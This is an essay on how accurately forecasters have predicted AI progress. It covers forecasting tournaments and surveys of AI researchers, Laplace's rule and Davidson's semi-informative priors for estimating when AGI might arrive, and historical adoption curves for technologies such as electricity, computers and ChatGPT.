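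The forecasters, who had underestimated AI progress, overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

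Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. These results support using base rates in general, but not every use of them. A forecaster who assumed no change in AI's mathematical ability after 2022 would have been badly wrong.

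The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risk, and found that the correlations between accuracy and the various risk estimates were all close to zero. So neither people who worry about AI nor people who don't can use the scores to show that the better forecasters agree with them. The test was crude, however, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with how AI might cause a disaster.

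### Events that can only come early

A question that asks when something will happen resolves early only if the event comes early. This can make good forecasters look too slow.

Suppose forecasters expect 40 inventions to arrive at a steady two a year from 2021 to 2040, and they are exactly right. They can't tell which will come first, so they give every invention the same median date, the end of 2030. At the end of 2025, an auditor checks only the ten inventions that have arrived. All ten came before their median date, so the auditor reports that the forecasters expected progress to be too slow.

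Checking only the inventions that have already arrived makes the forecasts look too late, the reverse of the bias that makes every expired forecast of human-level AI a failure. The forecasters gave each of the 40 inventions a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2025, so any that arrived by then came before its median date. A fair check also includes the inventions that have not arrived. Across all 40, the forecasts implied an average of ten arrivals by the end of 2025, and ten inventions arrived.

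The Olympiad question in the XPT is open to this objection. It asked participants to forecast the year in which AI would win gold. If AI had failed in July 2025, the question would have stayed open and been left out of the scoring, as the question on the date of advanced AI was. The other three questions asked how high the scores would be, so they would have resolved even if progress had been slow. Without the Olympiad question, the average probability given to what happened rises from 9.7% to 12.2% for superforecasters and from 24.6% to 30% for experts. Both groups still underestimated AI, but the evidence for this is then limited to three tests of language models.

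### Three surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation (full automation of labour). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the dates by which the combined forecasts in each survey reached 50%.

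| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for HLMI hardly changed over the six years between the first two surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the third survey, a year later. ChatGPT appeared between the second survey and the third. The respondents' answers depended heavily on the wording of the questions, so the drop may not mean that they thought the earlier dates were too late. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates in the last two columns should be close together, but they are between 69 and 104 years apart. The surveys also asked half the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. In 2023 the first half put the 50% point 17 years away and the second half put it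 34 years away, a larger difference than the 13-year drop after ChatGPT.

Nobody can score the surveys' forecasts for human-level AI yet, but the surveys also asked about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. The blogger Scott Alexander graded the forecasts for 32 of these in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. He found that the 2016 respondents had predicted six milestones too late and six too early, and he praised their accuracy. For the 2022 respondents, he counted nine milestones that arrived before their median date and none that arrived after it.

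The second score, nine to nil, clearly shows the early-resolution effect. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so by June 2023 no forecast could yet have proved too early, and any milestone already reached had to count as an underestimate of progress.

A fairer test also counts the milestones that AI had not reached. AI had already reached three of the nine when the survey went out, leaving 29 open. It reached six of these by June 2023, five of them with ChatGPT. Alexander reports that respondents had given almost all the milestones it reached less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. If they had given all 29 the full 10%, they would have expected AI to reach about three. On that assumption, their forecasts were too slow by a factor of two, mostly because of ChatGPT.

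Two other errors count more heavily against the respondents. They expected the five ChatGPT milestones to take between four and ten years, but they took three months. They also gave future dates to things AI had already done. The median respondent in 2022 expected AI to beat top professionals at poker in 2027, but a program had done so in 2019. The early-resolution effect can't explain that error. Some respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a milestone AI had already reached, but Alexander notes that they gave much the same answers for the ChatGPT milestones, which AI had not yet reached.

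The same correction makes the 2016 survey look less balanced than Alexander thought. The six milestones that came early all had a median date of 2026, so in 2023 they could not have been late. Nine milestones had median dates before 2023. According to Alexander's table, AI reached one of these on time and three up to a year late, and had not reached the other five. That makes eight late, although he counts six. Selection explains part of this too, because the tasks with the earliest dates will tend to be the ones whose difficulty respondents had most underestimated. Still, these nine show no sign of a bias towards slow forecasts.

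Forecast accuracy seems to depend more on the kind of task. In 2016 researchers gave dates that were too early for laundry, telephone banking and several video games, and too late for writing simple programs, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Their largest error was in mathematics, where their median date for AI proving theorems fit for the best journals was 2066. The 2022 respondents moved it to 2037, and AI systems were producing such theorems by 2026.

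Alexander's explanation is that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable and give the same number whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had kept to the same number. Grace and colleagues found that the predicted dates for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016 had moved later. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, but the average change was only one year.

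### Forecasts with a fixed date

The early-resolution effect disappears when every question asks for a value on a set date. Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament of 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) checked where each true value fell within the range that the forecasters had thought possible. Over all the questions, the true values landed about equally often in each tenth of that range, as they should if forecasts are unbiased.

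The errors balanced out because forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI) and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though this could be chance. Prieto doubts that some of these measures have much to do with AI. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the count of new papers over six months depends on when conferences set their deadlines. The forecasts also only narrowly beat chance. An earlier analysis, from 2021, of 64 AI questions on Metaculus found weak signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

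The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
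|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
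| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

This group's benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate, apart from a large miss on hacking and a small overestimate on software. The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect, partly by luck. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Those who answered after the announcement overshot by about ten points, which happened to offset the earlier underestimates.

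The group's forecasts were least accurate on revenue. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct one, $6.4 billion, respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Even people who expected human-level AI within a few years underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow, and they overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better on the benchmarks than those who expected it later.

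The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since 2025. In spring 2026 the institute asked the panel to forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the best AI completes 80% of the time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that this length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was more than four fifths of the increase the median expert had expected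 by the end of the year.

Another of the panel's questions was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard problems in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute put it to 277 experts in August and September 2025, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives their forecast as 60% by 2040. The question can close before the end of 2040 only with a yes, so an early yes doesn't by itself make 60% a bad forecast. Spread evenly over the period, 60% is about 4% a year, so a yes would be a real surprise in the first year or two but not in the late 2030s.

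### Whose forecasts were too slow

Forecasters tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests of language, mathematics and programming. This bias was largest among superforecasters in 2022, smaller among the tournament's experts, and small or absent among the people who followed AI closely enough to answer the AI Digest survey. On questions about laundry, video games, computing power and public concern, forecasters more often expected change too soon. The main exception outside the benchmarks was revenue, which they underestimated.

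The most bullish forecasters have instead overestimated AI progress. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then speeds up sharply. When the group checked its predictions in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it found that progress was about 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

The benchmark results don't justify subtracting a fixed number of years from every AI timeline. Someone who expects rapid gains on tests but thinks the tests leave out most of what people do at work has no reason to change their date because of high scores. Forecasters have also reacted to their own misses. In 2022, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. In the spring 2026 survey, most panellists thought it likely that AGI would arrive before 2100, and if it did, the median superforecaster expected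 it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The definitions differ, so the dates aren't comparable across surveys, but the superforecasters no longer expect a later date than the experts. Subtracting years from their current forecast because of their 2022 errors would probably correct for those errors twice.

Forecasters have also revised their AGI timelines in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individuals who have published several forecasts. They mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. Anyone who had concluded from the 2023 and 2024 revisions that AGI forecasts only move earlier would have been wrong in 2025.

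## Estimating the arrival of AI from decades without success

Sceptics can also argue from the lack of success alone, without referring to forecasters. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since the Dartmouth conference of 1956. They haven't succeeded in 70 years, so, the argument goes, they are unlikely to succeed in the next few. The reference class is years of AI research, and the base rate of success is zero out of 70.

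A sensible estimate of when human-level AI will arrive has to allow for a first success. Taken literally, a base rate of zero means that it will never arrive, and the same reasoning would rule out every other first achievement. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance of a first success, and people now apply it to AI and to other things that have never happened, such as human extinction.

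### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. To apply his answer to AI, we treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. Before the first trial we know nothing about p, so we count every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose the yearly chance of success, p, is drawn at random between 0 and 1. Another random number is then drawn for each year, and the year is a success if its number is lower than p. Seventy failures in a row mean that p is the lowest of 71 random numbers. Each is equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability of this is 1/71. Likewise, the probability of eighty failures in a row is 1/81. If the first 70 years have failed, the chance that the next ten will fail too is 1/81 divided by 1/71, or 71/81. The chance of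 at least one success in those ten years is therefore 10/81, about 12%.

In general, after n failures,

chance of success at the next trial = 1/(n + 2)

chance of at least one success in the next m trials = m/(n + m + 1).

After 70 years without success, the rule gives a 1/72 chance, or 1.4%, of success in the next year. The cumulative chance reaches 50% after another 71 years, in 2097. In effect, the rule predicts that a search will go on for about as long as it has already lasted.

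*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, found serious problems with this calculation. Before any failures, the rule gives AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Nobody who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have accepted those odds in 1956. The rule's initial probability is far too high, and only failures lower it. Davidson compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month, when we know that most buildings last much longer.

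The chance of success in the first decade also depends on how long a trial lasts. It is 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. The length hardly matters by now, since monthly trials still give about 12% for the next ten years. But the start date matters a great deal. Davidson mentions 2000 as a possible start, because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then. Counting from 2000 leaves only 26 failures and raises the chance for the next ten years to 27%. Counting from 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols, lowers it to 2.6%.

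The rule treats every year as an equal trial. But the field had perhaps ten researchers in 1956, while one count found 22,400 people publishing AI research in 2019. So a failure in 1957 is much weaker evidence that the problem is hard than a failure in 2019.

### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson's main repair is to replace Laplace's 50% with a more realistic "first-trial probability", the chance we would have given to success in the first year before anyone had tried. If that chance is 1/N, the formulas become

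chance of success at the next trial = 1/(N + n)

chance of at least one success in the next m trials = m/(N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. (The full version divides n by a number that describes how firmly we hold the initial guess. A higher number makes failures count for less. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1, as here.)

Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of success within the first century of work. After 70 years without success, the chance is 1/370, or 0.27%, for the next year and 10/379, or 2.6%, for the next ten. The table compares the chance of success in the first ten years of AI research with the chance in the ten years after 70 failures.

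| First-trial probability | First ten years | Ten years after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure are devastating for someone who expected quick success and make almost no difference to someone who expected a long wait. A sceptic who gives human-level AI a 1% chance in the next decade isn't really relying on the failures. That figure comes from an assumption that the problem would probably take about a thousand years, which the sceptic would have to defend separately. In a shorter summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson concludes that the failures up to 2020 rule out giving AGI much more than a 15% chance by 2036, but can't by themselves justify going below 5%. (One formula in the summary misprints Laplace's rule, with a 1 where the 2 should be. Before the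 first trial, it would make success certain.)

The failures are also weak evidence that human-level AI is impossible. Suppose someone in 1956 thought there was a 20% chance it was impossible, and otherwise used a first-trial probability of 1/300. After 70 years without success, they should have raised that 20% to only about 24%.

Since so much depends on the first-trial probability, it matters where 1/300 comes from. Davidson used four reference classes:

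- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years. Depending on how far one trusts them, they suggest anything from 1/3000 to 1/50.
- Other transformative technologies that scientists are working on now. The chance has to be below about 1/100, or the same reasoning would predict far more breakthroughs than actually happen.
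- Developments that transformed work and society. Davidson counts two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and derives an upper limit of 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures, which suggest about 1/170.

Davidson gives the first class the most weight, but its eleven examples are all successes, so it has an obvious survivorship problem. He tries to correct for this with the 1/300 figure, which is based on judgement rather than a count of failed projects. He calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

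### Counting effort instead of years

Because some years see more research than others, Davidson also counted trials by the amount of work done. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, so a faster-growing field has more trials each year. The number of US researchers grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while AI research has grown by about 11% a year, so each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 become 159 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, compared with 4% when every year counts the same. After 70 years without success, the same method gives a 5% chance for the next ten years, instead of 2.6%.

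In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system. Computation has grown much faster than the number of researchers, so this version gives higher chances still. It also needs more guesswork, because Davidson had to decide how much extra computation is equivalent to a given amount of extra research. He relied partly on speculative comparisons with the computation done by brains and by evolution.

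These are his estimates, made in 2021, of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson then averaged the different versions, giving less weight to those under which AGI would probably have arrived already, and some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% probability by 2100. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the 8% would fall to 4.6%, largely because fewer years would be left.

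### Objections and replies

A common objection to the framework is that it treats research like a series of lottery draws, when AI had no chance of reaching human level in 1957 because too many earlier steps were missing. Davidson discusses this objection in his reply to two of his reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He tried models in which AGI needs several separate achievements, while keeping the chance of success in the first century at 25%. These models make early success much less likely, so more of the 25% falls in later decades. With calendar years as trials, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% if two achievements are needed and to 6.9% if a hundred are.

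That reply works only if we don't know how many achievements are still missing. In another calculation, Davidson assumed that three unrelated achievements were missing and that researchers had been working on each since 1956. Even with Laplace's generous starting odds for each, the chance of completing all three by 2036 was only 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single one. So a sceptic can get a very low probability from the framework, but only by taking the inside view, as Dreyfus did in the 1960s, and explaining which achievements are missing and why progress on one wouldn't help with the others.

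Another reviewer disliked the use of a single probability. We might give heads a 50% chance both for a coin we know to be fair and for a coin we know nothing about, but we should be much less sure of the figure for the second coin. The reviewer also thought the report must have missed important factors, such as a government turning against AI research. Davidson accepted that it probably had, and described his results as one perspective among several.

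A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's visual guide to the framework, objected more bluntly that no clear-cut "first trial" exists, so its probability is meaningless and the whole prior is "useless". This seems too harsh, because we don't have to picture a first trial to use the formula. We can choose a chance of success over the first 20 or 100 years and work backwards to the first-trial probability, and the answer then hardly changes if we switch from years to months. But the commenter is right that we can't observe this probability, and it is still a guess however we calculate it.

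Others worry that the method would assign a sizable probability to absurd events, such as an alchemist finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be very different from those for AGI. People looked for the stone for centuries, no serious field is devoted to finding it now, and experts think it is impossible. Most experts think AGI is possible in principle, and human beings are an existing example of general intelligence.

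### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Davidson considered mathematical conjectures the least relevant of his four classes because proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. But they have the best data, so they are a useful test of Laplace's rule. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. The project estimated what share of conjectures were still open a given number of years after being proposed, including unsolved conjectures for as long as they had been open. An average over solved conjectures alone would have left out many of the longest waits.

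The half-life of open conjectures was about 100 years. The best-fitting curve had a half-life of 117 years, so an open conjecture has roughly a 0.6% chance of being resolved in any given year.

Laplace's rule fails this test badly. If each year counts as a trial, the rule predicts that half of all conjectures will be resolved in their first year and fewer than 1% will still be open after 117 years, but about half are. The curve also decays at a constant rate, so a conjecture that has been open for 70 years is about as likely to be resolved next year as a new one. If human-level AI were like one of these conjectures, it would have about a 6% chance of arriving in the next ten years, however long people had already been trying.

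The list has its own selection effects. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the waits look too short. They may also remember a conjecture because it was hard, which would make the waits look too long. Few of the conjectures have been open for more than a century or two. The number of mathematicians has also grown enormously, which could hide a tendency for old problems to be harder than new ones.

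The half-life also describes how fast people solved problems without AI. Scientific American reported that language models at first helped with the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős mostly by searching the literature, although in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. Progress then came quickly. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), models solved more than half of the First Proof problems, a set of research questions mathematicians compiled to test AI. By August, language models had begun to refute long-standing conjectures and to solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars each, according to *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026). The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported the mathematician Timothy Gowers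 as saying that on two occasions GPT 5.6 Pro solved a problem at the first attempt after he had spent considerable time on it.

After a change like this, the old rate is a poor guide, but we can't immediately estimate a new one. Suppose 1,000 conjectures are open and mathematicians resolve six a year, as the half-life implies. Then an AI system tries all of them and resolves 100 in one year. The average over the past century rises only to about seven a year, but 100 a year is a poor forecast too, because the system has already failed to solve the remaining 900. The rate may fall until a better system arrives and then jump again.

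The same problem affects the count of failed years in AI research. Most of the 70 years went into methods that researchers have since abandoned, on computers far weaker than today's. If those attempts never had a realistic chance, their failure is weak evidence about current methods, and we can reasonably start counting later. But with a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting from 2000 only raises the chance of success in the next ten years from 2.6% to 3%. To get a much higher figure, we would also have to argue that the new methods have a better chance of success each year than the old ones had.

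### What counts as success

Counting 70 failures also assumes that human-level AI doesn't exist yet, which depends partly on the definition. The strictest definitions are the two in the AI Impacts surveys, which cover every task and every occupation, including physical ones. AI in late 2026 clearly meets neither, as the limits on driverless taxis show.

Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. This definition leaves out physical work, so AI is closer to meeting it, but AI still falls short, for instance in reading medical scans. In 2021 Davidson listed tasks on which AI was nowhere near human performance, including writing a novel, running a company and doing scientific research. Scientific research no longer belongs on that list, at least in mathematics.

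The definition of "advanced AI" in the 2022 forecasting tournament is harder to apply. AI systems now do very well on two of its four parts, the exam questions and the programming problems, but a single system has to pass all four, including the video-game test and the two-hour Turing test. Whether a system passes a looser Turing test depends on how long the conversation lasts and how skilled the judges are.

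Researchers have already met the goals that Herbert Simon set in 1957 for chess and for proving important new theorems. The base rate of zero comes from counting only the final goal, not what researchers achieved on the way.

If a tunnelling crew has dug for 70 months without breaking through, its chance of breaking through next month depends on how much rock is left. Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how much work remains, and acknowledges that his method is less useful when we can measure progress towards the goal. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term estimates too high, because AI was still so far from human level, but by late 2026 it more likely makes them too low.

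Bayes' rule shows how much the omitted evidence could matter. Suppose we start from the 2.6% chance that human-level AI will arrive in the next ten years, and judge that AI's present abilities are ten times as likely if it will as if it won't. The chance rises to 21%. If those abilities are twice as likely, the chance rises to 5%, and if they are 50 times as likely, to 58%.

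## Technology adoption curves as a guide to the spread of AI

An AI that can do a task changes the economy only once people and firms use it. People draw opposite conclusions from how long earlier technologies took to spread.

Some people expect AI to take decades to raise productivity (output per unit of labour and equipment), as electricity and computers did. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) takes a version of this view and predicts that AI will transform the economy "on the timescale of decades". Others say that each technology spreads faster than the one before, and that ChatGPT broke every record by reaching 100 million users in about two months. The two sides disagree partly because the first measures output, while the second counts users, however little they use the technology.

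### Electric motors and computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David replied that electricity had gone through a similar phase. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000) gives the figures. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations for electric lighting in 1881, but at the end of that decade electric motors supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it passed 50% only in the 1920s. By 1929 it was about 78% (Devine 1983). Manufacturing productivity surged between 1919 and 1929, roughly four decades after Edison's first stations.

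A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor changed little else. David found that productivity surged later, as factories gave the machines their own motors. He argues that any technology with uses across the whole economy needs new equipment, skills, regulations and ways of organising work, which typically take decades to put in place. Some of the gains also don't appear in measured output, such as the benefit to customers when airlines used computers to take telephone bookings around the clock.

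The forty-year delay isn't inherent to electricity, though. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright don't attribute the productivity surge of the 1920s to technology alone, and point to differences between electrification in the United States and in Britain.

David found that computers grew at almost the same rate in their early years as the electric motors that drove individual machines. Another of his comparisons seems to support the claim that technologies spread faster and faster. Electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of factory power, while computers took 18 years, from 1979 to 1997, to make the same climb as a share of the services that businesses get from their equipment. But the computer figures include improvements in quality, and the motor figures count only horsepower.

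### The shape of an adoption curve

The share of people who use a successful technology usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn across the American Midwest in 1957. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, describe the curve with three numbers, for its position in time, its speed and its ceiling. We can write it as

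share in year t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the speed and m is the year in which the share reaches half the ceiling. (The formula has no first year, because the share never falls quite to zero, so m does the work of a start date.) Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years.

It is very hard to estimate the ceiling of an adoption curve from early data. Suppose surveys find that 1% of households own a new gadget, then 1.6% a year later and 2.7% the year after that. A curve with a ceiling of 90% and a speed of 0.5 fits these figures, and so does one with a ceiling of 30% and a speed of 0.52.

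| Years since first survey | Ceiling of 90% | Ceiling of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 56% | 26% |
| 20 | 90% | 30% |

No one could tell the two curves apart in the first three years using an ordinary survey. The ceiling shows up in the data only when growth starts to slow, and by then much of the adoption has happened.

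The S-curve describes only the share of people who use a technology at all. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies don't follow an S-curve when the measure includes how intensively people use them.

### Choosing the start date

Suppose an engineer builds the first laundry-folding robot in 1990, a company starts selling one to hospitals in 2005, and a mass-market home model appears in 2020. By 2030 half of all households own one. Reaching half of households took 40 years from the invention, 25 from the first sale and 10 from the home model. All three figures are correct, but it would be a mistake to compare the 10 years from this robot's mass-market release with 40 years from another technology's invention.

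Claims about record adoption speed often depend on the start date chosen for each technology. In a report on how people use its AI models, Anthropic (2025) dates the personal computer from the first mass-market machine in 1981 and notes that it took another 20 years to reach most American homes. Anthropic also says the internet took around five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. Fink and colleagues, who are interested in inventions, date the personal computer from 1973 and the internet from 1983.

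For generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), most comparisons start with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Counting from then, it took less than three years to reach just over half of American adults. It took about five years counting from 2020, when OpenAI opened its GPT-3 language model to outside developers, and almost 70 counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956. The ChatGPT launch is a reasonable starting point for comparing consumer products, but ChatGPT spread quickly partly because computers, phones and the internet were already widespread. Early buyers of personal computers had to pay for an expensive machine, while people could try ChatGPT free on devices they already owned.

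The start date matters just as much for the productivity lag. David mentions that US labour productivity began to grow faster in 1997, although economists at the time weren't sure that computers were the cause. That was 16 years after the first mass-market personal computer, but more than 40 years after businesses began using computers. Counting from ChatGPT, productivity growth would speed up around 2038 if generative AI followed the personal computer, or around 2060 if it followed electricity, with electricity's lag counted from Edison's power stations. Two cases are too few to show which is the better guide.

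We can answer some questions without choosing a start date. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) compares generative AI and the internet in 16 European countries at similar levels of overall use, instead of at the same number of years after launch. This is a good way to study who adopts a technology first, but it can't show which of the two spread faster.

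The chart of how long various apps took to reach 100 million users has other faults. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise it in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends join, and with Spotify, which at first required an invitation, and Netflix, which required a subscription. Pokémon Go and Threads, a social network that drew its first users from Instagram, grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, and Threads then proved disappointing.

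Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that ChatGPT had apparently only doubled to 200 million users a year later, and took this as a sign that growth had slowed once the curious had tried it. But growth picked up again. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion for all its products in September 2026. Neither the first two months nor the slowdown after them was a good guide to growth in the following years.

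### Adoption lags in 166 countries

The largest historical record comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, in which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) estimate how many years passed between the invention of a technology and its adoption in each country. The paper covers 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. The estimated lag averages 45 years. A draft with the same title (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) gives a slightly higher average of 47 years, with a median of 35 years and a standard deviation of 39 years, so the lags varied widely.

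Comin and Hobijn inferred the adoption dates from the shape of each country's curve, since growth is steepest just after a technology arrives and then flattens. Argentina's merchant fleet, for example, was still growing steeply when the American one had levelled off, so the method gives Argentina a later adoption date. In the 2008 draft, they had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs and kept 836. Most of the rejected estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before anyone invented it.

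The 45-year average lag does not mean that AI will take 45 years to spread through the United States. The average includes many poor countries, and the American lag is usually much shorter. For steamships it was 25 years, compared with about a century in half the countries. The lag also ends when a country takes up a technology, which can be long before most people there use it.

Comin and Hobijn found that technologies invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years sooner after their invention, on average, with almost the same trend before and after 1950. They point out that this trend can't continue forever. Fink and colleagues, who extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, estimate a lag of six years for the internet, which they date from 1983. If the lag kept shrinking by 4.3 years per decade, it would reach zero for technologies invented in about 1997 and become negative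 for later ones, which is impossible.

The average lag in the extended data is 41 years, and the shortest is two years, for 4G mobile networks. But several features of the data make recent technologies look faster than they are:

- Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory cell of 1954 and electric cars from a prototype of 1973, which gives lags of 56 and 37 years. They date the mobile networks from their commercial launch.
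- For mobile networks, the data count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.
- The data end in 2023. A technology from 2009 can't yet show a lag of more than 14 years, while steamships have had more than two centuries to show a long one. Countries that a new technology has yet to reach don't count towards its average.

The study's summary also gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies since 2000. Only two technologies in the study are that recent, 3G and 4G, and the detailed estimates of their lags are seven and two years. The 15-year figure is closer to the average for all the study's technologies invented since 1950, which is about 17 years.

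Some of the acceleration is probably real. The average lag was 51 years for telephones and 14 for personal computers, and both required people to acquire a device. But 4G is not a sound basis for extrapolating to AI.

### Technologies that never spread

The sociologist Everett Rogers, whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* popularized adoption curves, warned of a "pro-innovation bias" in diffusion research. Researchers tended to assume that everyone should adopt an innovation, and they mostly studied innovations that had succeeded, because those leave a record of adoption.

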